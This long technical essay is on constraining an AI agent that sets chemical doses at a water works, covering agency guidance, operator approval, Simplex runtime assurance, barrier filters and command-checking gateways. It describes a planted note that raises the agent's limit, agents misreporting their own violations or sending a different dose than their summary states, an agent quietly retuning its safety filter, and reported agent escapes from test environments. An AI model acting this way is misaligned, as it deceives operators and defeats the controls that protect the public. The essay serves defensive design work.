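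Operators also need to be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want them to set thresholds in advance for abandoning the AI, and to add the steps for bypassing it to their safety procedures. For the water works, the conventional fallback is very simple. An ordinary controller multiplies the metered flow by 5 and sets the result as the dose, which gives 50 grams a minute at a flow of 10 and 20 grams at a flow of 4. It could take over whenever the agent misses a turn, so that a crash would not leave the pump running at an old dose.

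The agencies tell plants to check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI. An agent might still save chemicals by anticipating changes in the raw water, but the works should know how large that saving is before it accepts a new risk of overdosing the tank.

Manual operation is harder to keep available. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI also cited a risk in "growing dependency". An operator who has not set a dose by hand for two years is poorly prepared to take over from the agent or to judge the doses it proposes.

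### The May 2026 guidance

ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Dosing a public water supply is not low-risk, so a waterworks that followed this advice would let the agent draft maintenance schedules but would not give it access to the dosing pump.

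The guide is mainly about agents in IT systems and refers readers to the December document for governance in control networks, but its advice on approval applies well to those networks too. System designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent should have no part in that decision. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies name system resets and the deletion of critical records as actions requiring approval.

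Suppose the water works agent's instructions tell it to ask for approval before any dose that might exceed the limit. If its prompt gives the wrong flow, it judges 150 grams safe and does not ask. The instruction to ask is itself a stated constraint, so the same mistake defeats it. If the dosing tool holds every dose above 60 grams for approval, and the agent cannot edit the tool, the request for 150 grams reaches an operator even if the agent judged it safe.

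The designers must choose this trigger carefully. A tool that holds back only large changes, say more than 30% in one step, would miss the case of the stuck concentration sensor, where the agent raised the dose by a quarter each turn. A fixed ceiling of 60 would have stopped the first step, but it would not help if the flow fell and the usual dose became too much. The ceiling should therefore follow the metered flow.

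The agencies also recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain situations. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that has found a clear figure in a maintenance note will not escalate on these grounds, even if the figure is wrong.

### What an agent can reach

Newer guidance on "zero trust" could limit which parts of a plant an agent can affect. A zero-trust network verifies each communication, even from users and devices already inside it. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, summarises an April 2026 guide that recommends that plants define zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are controlled paths between zones. The works could give the agent its own identity and a single conduit to the dosing set point, with no path to the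 safety controller.

An agent with such an identity can still command a dose of 150 grams a minute. The command passes the network's checks because it comes from the agent and the agent is allowed to set doses. Old equipment may not support even those checks, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledges in its October 2026 guidance for defence networks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

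Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA, in another programme, wants operators to be able to disconnect their control networks from business networks and suppliers and run safely in isolation for weeks or months. An agent whose model runs in a supplier's data centre would stop working once disconnected. The fallback, either the simple controller or the people who remember how to dose by hand, would then have to run the works for those weeks or months.

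All of these documents are advice. CISA and its partners state that their guidance imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary, and ASD's ACSC describes its guide as general material. The NSA announced no deadline. A plant's binding duties come from laws, licences and mandatory standards.

### What the operator approves

Suppose the water works gives the agent write access anyway, and requires an operator to approve each dose. The agent takes a flow of 30 cubic metres a minute from the maintenance note. In its request, it reports that the flow has risen to 30 and asks to raise the dose from 50 to 150 to keep the concentration at 5. The operator divides 150 by 30, gets 5 and approves. This check confirms the agent's arithmetic but relies on the agent's figure for the flow, which is wrong.

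If the approval screen also takes the flow directly from the meter, the operator sees 10, calculates a concentration of 15 and refuses. The person, the training and the procedure are the same in both cases. The table shows the concentration, in grams per cubic metre, that an operator would calculate for each of four mistakes.

| Why the agent asks for too much | From the agent's own summary | From the command and the flow meter | From the command and a second flow measurement |
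|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a flow of 30 from a note and asks for 150 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| The meter has changed units, so it reads 167 and the agent asks for 833 | 5 | 5 | 83 |
| It adds a zero by mistake and sends 500 | 5, if the summary gives the dose it meant to send | 50 | 50 |
| A planted note raises the limit to 20, and it asks for 150 | 15, "within the limit" | 15 | 15 |

When the meter is wrong, the operator and the agent both rely on the same false reading, and only a separate measurement, such as the rate at which the storage tank fills, would show the real concentration. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors or their own senses. An attentive operator might also refuse a dose of 833 because the usual dose is 50.

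The planted note fails for a similar reason. An operator who knows that the limit is 10 refuses the dose on any of the screens, because the operator learned the limit through training and years at the works, and no note in the agent's prompt can change that knowledge. Approval is independent to the extent that the operator uses something the agent did not supply, such as an instrument, a memory or a phone call to a colleague at the tank.

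The approval screen must display the actual command, because an agent can write "dose: 50" in its summary and send 500 to the tool. Such a mismatch may not be an honest mistake, since agents in experiments by Lee and colleagues often misreported their own violations. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands, which would solve this part of the problem. The approval software would sign the exact command that the operator saw, and the gateway to the PLC would reject anything without a valid signature.

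A second reading is a much better safeguard than a better explanation from the agent. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for documentation of how the AI reached its decision, but concede that it is unclear whether current explanation techniques are good enough for control networks. If the agent has the wrong flow figure, it can give a clear and consistent explanation that is false. It helps more if the agent has to cite the source of each figure, as ASD's ACSC recommends for key information. An operator who reads "flow: 30, from maintenance log" may wonder why the figure did not come from the meter.

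#### How long the operator has

An operator who must approve a command before it runs has much more time to decide than one who can only intervene afterwards. While the agent waits for approval, the pump continues at 50 grams a minute, and with a steady flow the operator can take an hour. If the agent acts at once, the operator has about seven minutes to notice the change, understand it and reverse it before the tank passes the limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

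Waiting for approval can also be dangerous when the agent is right. Suppose the flow drops from 10 to 4 just after the agent's turn. The agent notices 15 minutes later and asks to cut the dose to 20 grams a minute, but the concentration has already risen from 5 to about 8.4. If the operator is at the other end of the site and can't approve the request within roughly four minutes, the SIS will shut the dosing line. Without the SIS, the tank would pass the limit about 12 minutes after the request.

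The designers could let the agent lower the dose without approval and require approval only for increases. This works for a chemical that is harmful only in excess. If the chemical is a disinfectant, an agent that lowers the dose by mistake sends out untreated water, so decreases need approval too. The designers then need to choose what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. Switching to the simple controller is a safer default than keeping the last dose.

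#### Approving 35,000 requests a year

An agent that sets the dose every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 requests a year. If one of them would cause an overdose, as in the earlier calculation, and operators question 1% of the rest, they will raise about 350 objections a year, and at most one will prevent an accident. They will therefore learn to object less. A system that is nearly always right encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

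CISA and its partners warn that too many false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that operators who trust the AI too much miss whatever it has missed. They advise plants to compare the number of false positives with the number of true positives. At the water works, a tool that requests approval only outside the normal range might send one request a week. About one request in 50 would then be dangerous, and the operator would have time to walk to the meter.

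The works can measure how reliably operators catch bad requests. Once a week, the approval software inserts a false request with a convincing explanation, and discards it even if the operator approves it. After 29 weeks without a mistake, the works could claim with 95% confidence that approval fails less than one time in ten for mistakes like those in the tests. The tests also give operators a reason to stay alert, because they see bad requests more often. If the tests include only obvious errors, such as an extra zero, they won't show much about whether operators would catch a plausible but wrong flow.

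#### Approval and the alarm

In the earlier risk calculation, the works missed its target by a factor of ten even with the SIS and the alarm in place. Adding human approval that fails one time in ten would close that gap on paper.

However, the operator who approves the dose may also be the one who responds to the alarm. Having approved 150 grams because the flow was supposedly 30, that operator may take the alarm for a sensor fault. Bridges and colleagues refuse credit to people for correcting their own errors for just this reason. If the SIS still fails once in 100 demands, but the response to the alarm fails half the time after a mistaken approval, the frequency is

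$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0005 \text{ a year}$$

Approval then halves the original 0.001 a year instead of dividing it by ten. The one-half figure is an assumption, but the remedy does not depend on its exact value. Either someone else should respond to the alarm, or the alarm should close the outlet automatically.

The result is worse if the operator sees only the agent's summary. Suppose half of the overdose requests look correct in the summary, and the operator catches 90% of the others. Approval would then fail to stop 55% of the overdose requests, before accounting for the alarm. It would deserve no credit as a protection layer, since a layer must usually reduce risk at least tenfold.

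### The case for more autonomy, and the critics

Supporters of wider use mainly cite the need for speed. Jones and colleagues write that ageing equipment and the spread of small generators require faster and more adaptive decisions than traditional methods can deliver. Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure* predicts "overwhelming pressure" on utilities to let AI make operational decisions. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of the software company Elastic argues that human-speed processes alone cannot counter machine-speed cyberattacks, though he still wants people to oversee critical decisions.

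The argument from speed has some force where a decision is both urgent and complicated, such as rerouting power after a storm has taken out several lines. It is much weaker at the water works, where a safety instrumented system (SIS) already acts within seconds of a reading crossing its threshold, without an operator or a language model. Speed is a reason to automate, but plants have automated urgent responses for decades using equipment with known failure rates.

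Supporters could also object that the May 2026 advice is circular. If agents may do only low-risk tasks until there is evidence that they are reliable, nobody will collect evidence from the risky ones. ASD's ACSC and its partners partly answer this by recommending that organisations increase an agent's autonomy in stages. Under the December design, engineers can also give an agent a copy of the plant's data, have it recommend a dose every 15 minutes while the simple controller runs the pump, and compare the two. The works would collect 35,000 recommendations a year without risking an overdose. It would still need decades to prove that the overdose rate is very low, but it might find out within a month if the rate is high.

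Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should treat the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents escaped test environments, as near-misses. He expects AI to find and exploit weaknesses within 15 minutes, while plants take months to discover an intrusion and recover. He recommends measures including segmented networks and minimal access rights, which also limit what a plant's own agent can do.

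After the US agencies' August 2026 warning about attacks on PLCs, John Watters of the security company iCounter called for direct funding and shared tools instead of another advisory. He said that a typical water utility has no security team for its control network. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes him as saying that it has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs".

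He was speaking about defence against attackers, but the December guidance recommends at least as much. It lists an inventory of AI components, a test system separate from the plant, regular audits, and staff who understand both the process and the AI. Some of the same staff are needed to approve an agent's actions. A small plant with one operator on the night shift has the strongest reason to let an agent control the dosing, but it also has the fewest people to check the actions the agent proposes.

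## Constraints enforced at the physical process

A lone operator on the night shift can't check every dose the agent proposes, but equipment at the tank can respond to the water itself. It acts the same way whether the agent misread the flow, followed a planted note or ignored its rule. The equipment still depends on assumptions about the plant, and some designs rely on many more than others.

The calculations below use the balance for the mixing tank, rearranged to give the rate at which the concentration $c$ changes:

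$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{u - Qc}{V}$$

The dose $u$ is in grams a minute, the flow $Q$ is normally 10 cubic metres a minute, and the volume $V$ is 100 cubic metres. The limit is 10 grams per cubic metre and the target is 5.

### Equipment that cannot do the harm

The pump limited to 100 grams a minute keeps the concentration within the limit of 10 at the normal flow without a sensor or software, but not when the flow falls to 4. If the pump then runs at full output, the concentration is still rising when it reaches 10, since $dc/dt = (100 - 4 \times 10)/100 = 0.6$. Starting from the target of 5, the tank passes the limit after about seven minutes.

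A smaller pump doesn't solve this. One that delivers 40 grams a minute is safe at a flow of 4, but at the normal flow it can only reach a concentration of 4, which is below the target of 5. The pump's capacity has to be at least 5 times the highest flow to reach the target, and at most 10 times the lowest flow to stay within the limit. A single fixed pump can therefore do both only if the highest flow is no more than twice the lowest.

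The works could instead fit a dosing pump that the passing water drives mechanically, whose stroke delivers at most 10 grams per cubic metre. The limit then holds at any flow, and the agent can't alter the piston over the network. This assumes that the drum contains a solution of the usual strength. If a supplier delivers a solution twice as strong, both kinds of pump deliver twice as many grams.

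### A separate trip

A trip is an automatic shutdown, such as the safety instrumented system (SIS) closing the dosing line at 9 grams per cubic metre. It uses neither the flow nor the agent's command, but it works only if the reading is correct, the valve closes, and the process is safe with the dosing stopped.

The sensor also has to respond fast enough. At a dose of 150 grams a minute, the concentration takes about 110 seconds to rise from 9 to 10. At 300 grams a minute it takes 29 seconds, and at 833 grams a minute, the dose from the earlier unit mix-up, it takes eight. A sensor that needs a minute to respond is adequate for the first dose but too slow for the other two. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold for the most the pump can deliver, not for the largest dose they expect the agent to request.

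### Safe and recoverable states

A plant can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. They therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that obeys the limit at this moment. A safe set $S$ is a part of the constraint set that the plant, under a given controller, never leaves:

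$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \geq t_0$$

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the backup controller, taking over in that state, would keep the plant within its limits from then on. Together, these states form the recoverable set. Because the definition includes the controller, whether a state is safe depends on what will be running the plant.

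Suppose the backup in the water works is the simple controller that multiplies the metered flow by 5. Then $dc/dt = Q(5 - c)/V$, which is negative whenever the concentration is above 5. If the backup could take over instantly, every concentration up to 10 would be recoverable, whatever the flow.

In practice, the sensor, the software and the pump all take time. Suppose the pump can deliver 300 grams a minute and keeps doing so for $d$ minutes after the concentration reaches the switching point $c_s$. A cautious designer assumes that the concentration keeps rising at its initial rate during the delay:

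$$c_s + d \times \frac{300 - 10c_s}{100} = 10$$

The rise slows a little because the water carries away more of the chemical as the concentration grows. The exact solution is $c_s = 30 - 20e^{d/10}$, which allows a slightly later switch.

| Delay | Switching point, cautious estimate | Switching point, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| 30 seconds | 8.95 | 8.97 |
| 1 minute | 7.78 | 7.90 |
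| 2 minutes | 5.00 | 5.57 |

With a two-minute delay, the cautious designer has to set the switch to the backup at 5 grams per cubic metre, which is the operators' target. The backup would then take over during normal operation, and the agent would hardly ever run the pump. A faster sensor or a smaller pump would fix this. Even if the water stopped flowing, a pump limited to 100 grams would add only 2 grams per cubic metre in two minutes, so the designer could set the switch at 8, compared with 4 for the 300-gram pump.

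### A switch to a simple backup controller

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A capable but not fully verified controller runs the plant, and a simple, verified one takes over when the plant approaches the edge of the recoverable set. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the architecture to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to work by Sha in 2001, who described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

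ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, standardizes this method for aviation and calls it runtime assurance. The standard covers "complex functions", meaning any component that has not gone through the usual aerospace design checks, and names machine learning as an example. The table shows how the parts of runtime assurance apply to the water works.

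| Part in F3269 | Task | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Runs the system in normal operation | The AI agent |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for range and consistency | A program that compares the concentration, the dose and the flow |
| Safety monitor | Compares the system with a trigger threshold | A program that reacts at 9.66 |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its bounds | The simple controller |
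| Switch | Passes on exactly one source of commands | A gateway in front of the PLC |

The standard separates the trigger threshold from the bounds that the system must never leave, which in the tank are 9.66 and 10. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the system's coverage, which is the range of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it:

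$$D_{\text{covered}} = (D_{\text{recovery 1}} \cup D_{\text{recovery 2}} \cup \dots) \cap (D_{\text{monitor 1}} \cup D_{\text{monitor 2}} \cup \dots)$$

If the works has tested its monitor for flows between 2 and 15, and its simple controller for flows between 4 and 20, both are covered only between 4 and 15. The standard doesn't allow the arrangement to be used outside that range, so someone would have to take the agent off the pump when the flow drops to 3.

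A switch that reacts to the concentration has a practical advantage over testing the agent, because it works the same way after the supplier replaces the model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not reverify the safety mechanism when the main controller changes, and ASTM lists faster upgrades among the benefits of its standard, F3269. However, ASTM also tells designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed complex function. F3269 is an aircraft standard, written mainly for drones, so a water works can borrow its design but cannot claim compliance as proof of safety.

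Nagarajan and colleagues say that the enforcing parts must meet the same assurance level as the task they protect, which leaves open who certifies them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which even the backup controller can be unverified. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and a checker accepts it only if a simulation shows that the sequence ends safely. If a new proposal fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. The paper proves that this is safe if the simulation's model is right, and demonstrates it with neural networks that keep simulated groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. The checker and its model of the aircraft then have to be verified instead of the backup.

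Switching between the agent and the backup can also strain the equipment. If the agent keeps requesting 300 grams, the backup takes over at 9.66 and cuts the dose to 50. The concentration then drops slightly, and the agent regains control and requests 300 again. ASTM calls this repeated switching chattering and tells designers to prevent it. One remedy is a latched switch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator finding out why the agent requested 300 grams.

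### A filter that changes each command as little as possible

A filter can leave the agent in place and make only the smallest change to its command that keeps the plant safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls such a mechanism a shield. The shield can either come before the learning agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after it and overwrite only unsafe actions. Both versions need a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions are safe. The paper's examples include a controller for a water tank.

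A control barrier function does the same for quantities that vary continuously, such as a dose. It is a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the theory as the counterpart of stability theory, in which engineers prove that a system settles where they want it. Here they prove that it stays out of where they don't. For the tank, $h = 10 - c$, and the filter requires

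$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

The remaining margin may shrink, but by no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of itself each minute, so it never reaches zero. Since $dh/dt = -dc/dt$, inserting the balance for the tank gives

$$-\frac{u - Qc}{V} \geq -\alpha(10 - c), \quad \text{so} \quad u \leq Qc + \alpha V(10 - c)$$

At a concentration of 8 and with $\alpha = 0.05$ a minute, the largest permitted dose is $10 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 100 \times 2 = 90$ grams a minute. With one pump, the filter takes the smaller of the requested dose and this limit, so the pump delivers 50 if the agent requests 50, and 90 if it requests 150 or 833. With several pumps or valves, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the nearest permitted combination.

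The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table gives the largest permitted dose at the normal flow, in grams per minute.

| Concentration | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 300 |
| 8 | 90 | 100 | 180 |
| 9.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the filter acts exactly like the 100-gram pump. But when the flow drops to 4, the filter lowers its ceiling to 70 grams at a concentration of 5 and to 40 at the limit, which the pump cannot do. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent has more freedom, but the filter has to recalculate often, because if it approved 300 grams at a concentration of 5 and the pump held that dose until the agent's next turn, the tank would reach 24.

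*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems with a single tuning parameter. Earlier filters built from the same type of safe set typically intervened only at the set's boundary. The paper also offers a learned approximation that runs faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. A plant that used the approximation would still have to estimate how often a learned component fails.

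A filter keeps the concentration under the limit but doesn't ensure that the dose is right. Suppose the agent has the wrong flow and requests 150 grams all evening. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the concentration rises slowly from 5, passes 9 after about 32 minutes and then trips the SIS. The works would have to set the filter's limit below the SIS's trip limit, at 8.5 for instance. Even then, the concentration would stay close to 8.5 until somebody noticed, whereas the simple controller would bring it back to 5.

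### Results from aircraft and robots

The system with the longest record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which takes over from human pilots. It continuously predicts where a recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Because he was unconscious, he could not respond to a cockpit voice telling him to pull up or to three radio calls from his instructor. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS, which does not need a conscious pilot, recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

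Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*), so these are the developers' own figures. A count of saves leaves out the times when the system should have acted and did not, so it can't confirm the 98%. If that figure is right, the system fails about once in 50 demands, which would be reliable enough for a protection layer.

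The saves are still strong evidence for the principle, because the system did not need to detect that the student had passed out. It would have done the same for a pilot who was awake but watching the wrong terrain.

The results for learned controllers are more mixed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested filters on a robot arm that handled an open bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. A simple switching filter lifted the bag the least, but it let the arm move very little along the table. The paper's smoother barrier filter is meant to avoid that trade-off. Nobody could write an equation for "about to spill", so the filter had to learn the boundary from data.

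*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) goes further by letting people state the constraint in ordinary language. Over 50 scenes per task, its filters reduced collisions compared with no filter. When the filter had to infer obstacle positions from camera images instead of receiving them exactly, collision rates stayed high on two tasks, safely grabbing an object and safely wiping a surface. A separate filter applies the rule, so putting it in words doesn't make it a stated constraint on the controller, but the filter now has to interpret both a sentence and a picture.

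Engineers have begun to add barrier filters to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites one such filter that uses geometry to prevent collisions and another that enforces rules about the meaning of objects. Neither filter requires changes to the underlying model.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate supervisory layer for agents that control robots, using 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the other methods that checked actions before execution did equally well. It did better than they did when conditions changed after an action had started. The agent then continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with every case when there was no supervision during the action.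 The layer detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. For a tank whose flow can drop between two of the agent's turns, the 22.2% rate of unsafe continuation matters more than the 96.2% interception rate, and it is too high for a protection layer. It could be higher still with real sensors and motors.

### Wrong models and false readings

Errors in a model carry over to every limit calculated from it. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it. Some errors matter much less than others. Suppose the works closes half of the tank for cleaning without telling anyone, so that $V$ is actually 50. The switch at 9.66 now comes too late, and with the ten-second delay the concentration peaks at about 10.3. The barrier filter still keeps the concentration within the limit if it recalculates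 quickly, because at $c = 10$ its ceiling is 10 times the flow, which doesn't depend on the volume.

An error in the flow reading is far more serious for the filter. When the flow meter changes units and reads 167 instead of 10, the ceiling at a concentration of 5 becomes 860 grams, so the filter passes the agent's mistaken request for 833 grams. The simple controller would also request about 833 grams, because it multiplies the same reading by 5. The SIS doesn't use the flow reading and would still close the line, provided it acted fast enough for such a large dose.

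Designers can allow for errors of a known size. If the true flow may be anywhere between 8 and 12, the filter should calculate with 8, which lowers the ceiling from 90 to 74 grams at a concentration of 8. This is a robust barrier function, whose condition must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. No engineer would reasonably choose bounds wide enough to cover a change of units.

If the concentration sensor sticks at 4, a trip that relies on it never acts. The filter with $\alpha = 0.05$ calculates a ceiling of 70 grams and holds it, so at the normal flow the true concentration never settles above 7. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter would allow 340 grams. A low $\alpha$ therefore gives some protection against a bad sensor as well as a bad agent, though not at low flow. At a flow of 4, the filter with $\alpha = 0.05$ would allow 46 grams, enough to raise the true concentration to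 11.5.

Adding a second sensor helps if the two fail for different reasons. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that plain redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. ASTM requires designers to check independently measured values against known models of how the system behaves. In the tank, a dose of 122 grams and a flow of 10 cannot keep producing a concentration reading of 4, so the check should raise an alarm. The check is likely to catch an attacker who falsifies only one value, but an attacker who can falsify the dose, flow and concentration together can make them agree.

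The designers then have to decide what the protection should do when its data may be wrong. Auto GCAS doesn't act if a system that supports it has failed, because with false navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That leaves control with the pilot, who is usually competent. In the water works, the same rule would leave the agent running without protection, perhaps because of the same bad reading that misled the agent. It would be better there to stop the dosing and call someone when the data is doubtful.

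The protection can also stop running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the backup and the switching logic, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a reason to run both on a different computer from the agent, and to use a valve that closes when it loses power.

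### Hazards without a measurement or a safe stop

A barrier function needs a measured quantity. The tank's sensor measures only the concentration of the correct chemical, so it provides no such quantity for detecting the wrong chemical in the drum. The works could install an analyser that identifies the chemical, or fittings that accept only the correct drum. It could also use a learned filter to check a camera image of the label, but the robot results suggest caution about relying on that.

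Some processes also have no safe way to stop. An airliner in flight can't brake and stay where it is, as a car can. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that fly an aircraft in safe circles or move a spacecraft into an orbit that avoids a collision. Designers need to find a condition that the system can hold indefinitely, which takes knowledge of the particular process.

If the chemical in the tank is a disinfectant, stopping the pump is safe only for a while. Suppose the water needs at least 2 grams per cubic metre. The concentration takes about 15 minutes to fall below 2 after a trip at 9, but only nine minutes after a needless trip at the normal concentration of 5. The simple controller is a better backup here because it holds the tank at 5, but it requires a working flow meter. The works could close the line first, check the meter, and let the simple controller restart the pump. If the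 meter is broken, somebody has to close the outlet before the nine minutes are up.

### Needless trips and the off switch

Pilots may switch off a protection that acts too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out what counts as interference, they ran a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, they treated a recovery as justified if it started with less than 1.5 seconds left.

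In the water works, the equivalent would be to ask operators at what concentration they would shut the line themselves. Their answer may conflict with the calculated switching point, as it does when the delay is two minutes. A faster sensor is a better solution than a compromise threshold, because a threshold set too high would trigger the shutdown too late in a dangerous overdose. The acceptable balance between unnecessary and late interventions also depends on the equipment. Hobbs and colleagues compare a fighter jet with a lift, whose doors may reopen unnecessarily quite often because passengers can take the stairs.

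Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which made them trust it more. Giving an AI agent the same controls would undo the protection. An agent with write access could defeat the filter without switching it off, by changing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 50. The filter would keep running and its status light would stay green, but it would not restrict the 300-gram pump until the concentration reached 9.96, which is too late with a ten-second delay.

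ASTM requires the switch to accept its selection only from the safety monitor, and the recovery function to use only checked data. The works could apply the same rule by giving the agent a connection that carries only dose requests in and readings out. The threshold, $\alpha$ and the bypass would be on equipment that an engineer can change only on site. Engineers who tune the filter from home could no longer do so, and they may later press for a remote connection, which the agent might be able to reach.

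## Checks on an agent's commands before they are carried out

A filter or a trip at the tank needs a quantity to measure. Many commands an agent could send, such as starting the pump on a new drum or changing an alarm setting, have no such quantity. For these, the works can place a program between the agent and the plant to check each command before anything acts on it. The same program can check doses, which are the easiest commands to follow through the process.

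### One command, step by step

Suppose the agent runs outside the control network and can reach the PLC only through a small computer called the gateway. The flow is 10 cubic metres a minute, the concentration is 5 grams per cubic metre, and the pump is delivering 50 grams a minute. The agent has just read the maintenance note that gives the flow as 30.

The model produces a request to run the tool `set_dose` with the value 150. At this point the request is only text. The gateway intercepts it and splits it into the tool name, the number and the unit. It rejects any request it cannot split this way.

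To apply its rule, the gateway next reads the flow meter and looks up the last accepted dose in its own record. It ignores any explanation sent with the request, such as one that gives the flow as 30. The rule is that the dose divided by the flow must not exceed 10. With a dose of 150 and a measured flow of 10, the result is 15, so the request breaks the rule.

The gateway would have allowed a request for 50. For 150, it can reduce the dose to 100, refuse the request and leave the pump at 50, or hold the request for an operator. Reducing the dose to 100 keeps it within the limit but produces twice the target concentration. Refusing is harmless as long as the flow is steady. Holding the request subjects it to the delays and weaknesses of human approval.

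A refusal also becomes part of the agent's next prompt. An agent that still calculates with a flow of 30 may then request 140, 120 and then 100, which the gateway accepts. The concentration then climbs towards 10, even though the accepted command follows the rule. The gateway should therefore count refusals and hand the pump to the simple controller after, for instance, the second one.

### The reference monitor

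In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access to a resource. The classical requirements are that it runs on every access, that the programs it checks cannot tamper with it, and that it is small enough to verify completely. A limit inside the dosing tool fails the first requirement if the agent has another route to the PLC, and the second if the agent can edit the tool.

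Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, build a monitor that uses formal proof. The agent must state each intended action as mathematical constraints. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then determines whether the action is consistent with the safety rules. They tested the monitor on a series of bank transfers and on an attempt to take data out of a company. No attack succeeded, the monitor blocked no legitimate action, and in the bank test the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

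The proof assumes that the agent cannot bypass the monitor or alter the solver or the rules. These are the first two classical requirements, and engineers still have to build a plant that meets them. The third requirement favours simple checks. The tank needs only a program that divides a dose by a flow, which is much smaller than a general-purpose solver.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, these rules are all safety properties in the technical sense that every breach happens at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it. For example, a monitor can enforce "Never set a dose above 100" by stopping the run just before the first such dose. The rule "After every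 shutdown, start dosing again at some point" is not a safety property, because there is no definite moment of breach if the pump may still restart however long it has been off.

Adding a deadline to the rule, such as the nine minutes before a disinfectant runs too low, sets the exact moment when the agent breaks it. But a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce the rule, because stopping the agent doesn't start the pump.

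Later researchers studied a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold back a program's actions and insert others. For example, if the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, an edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both.

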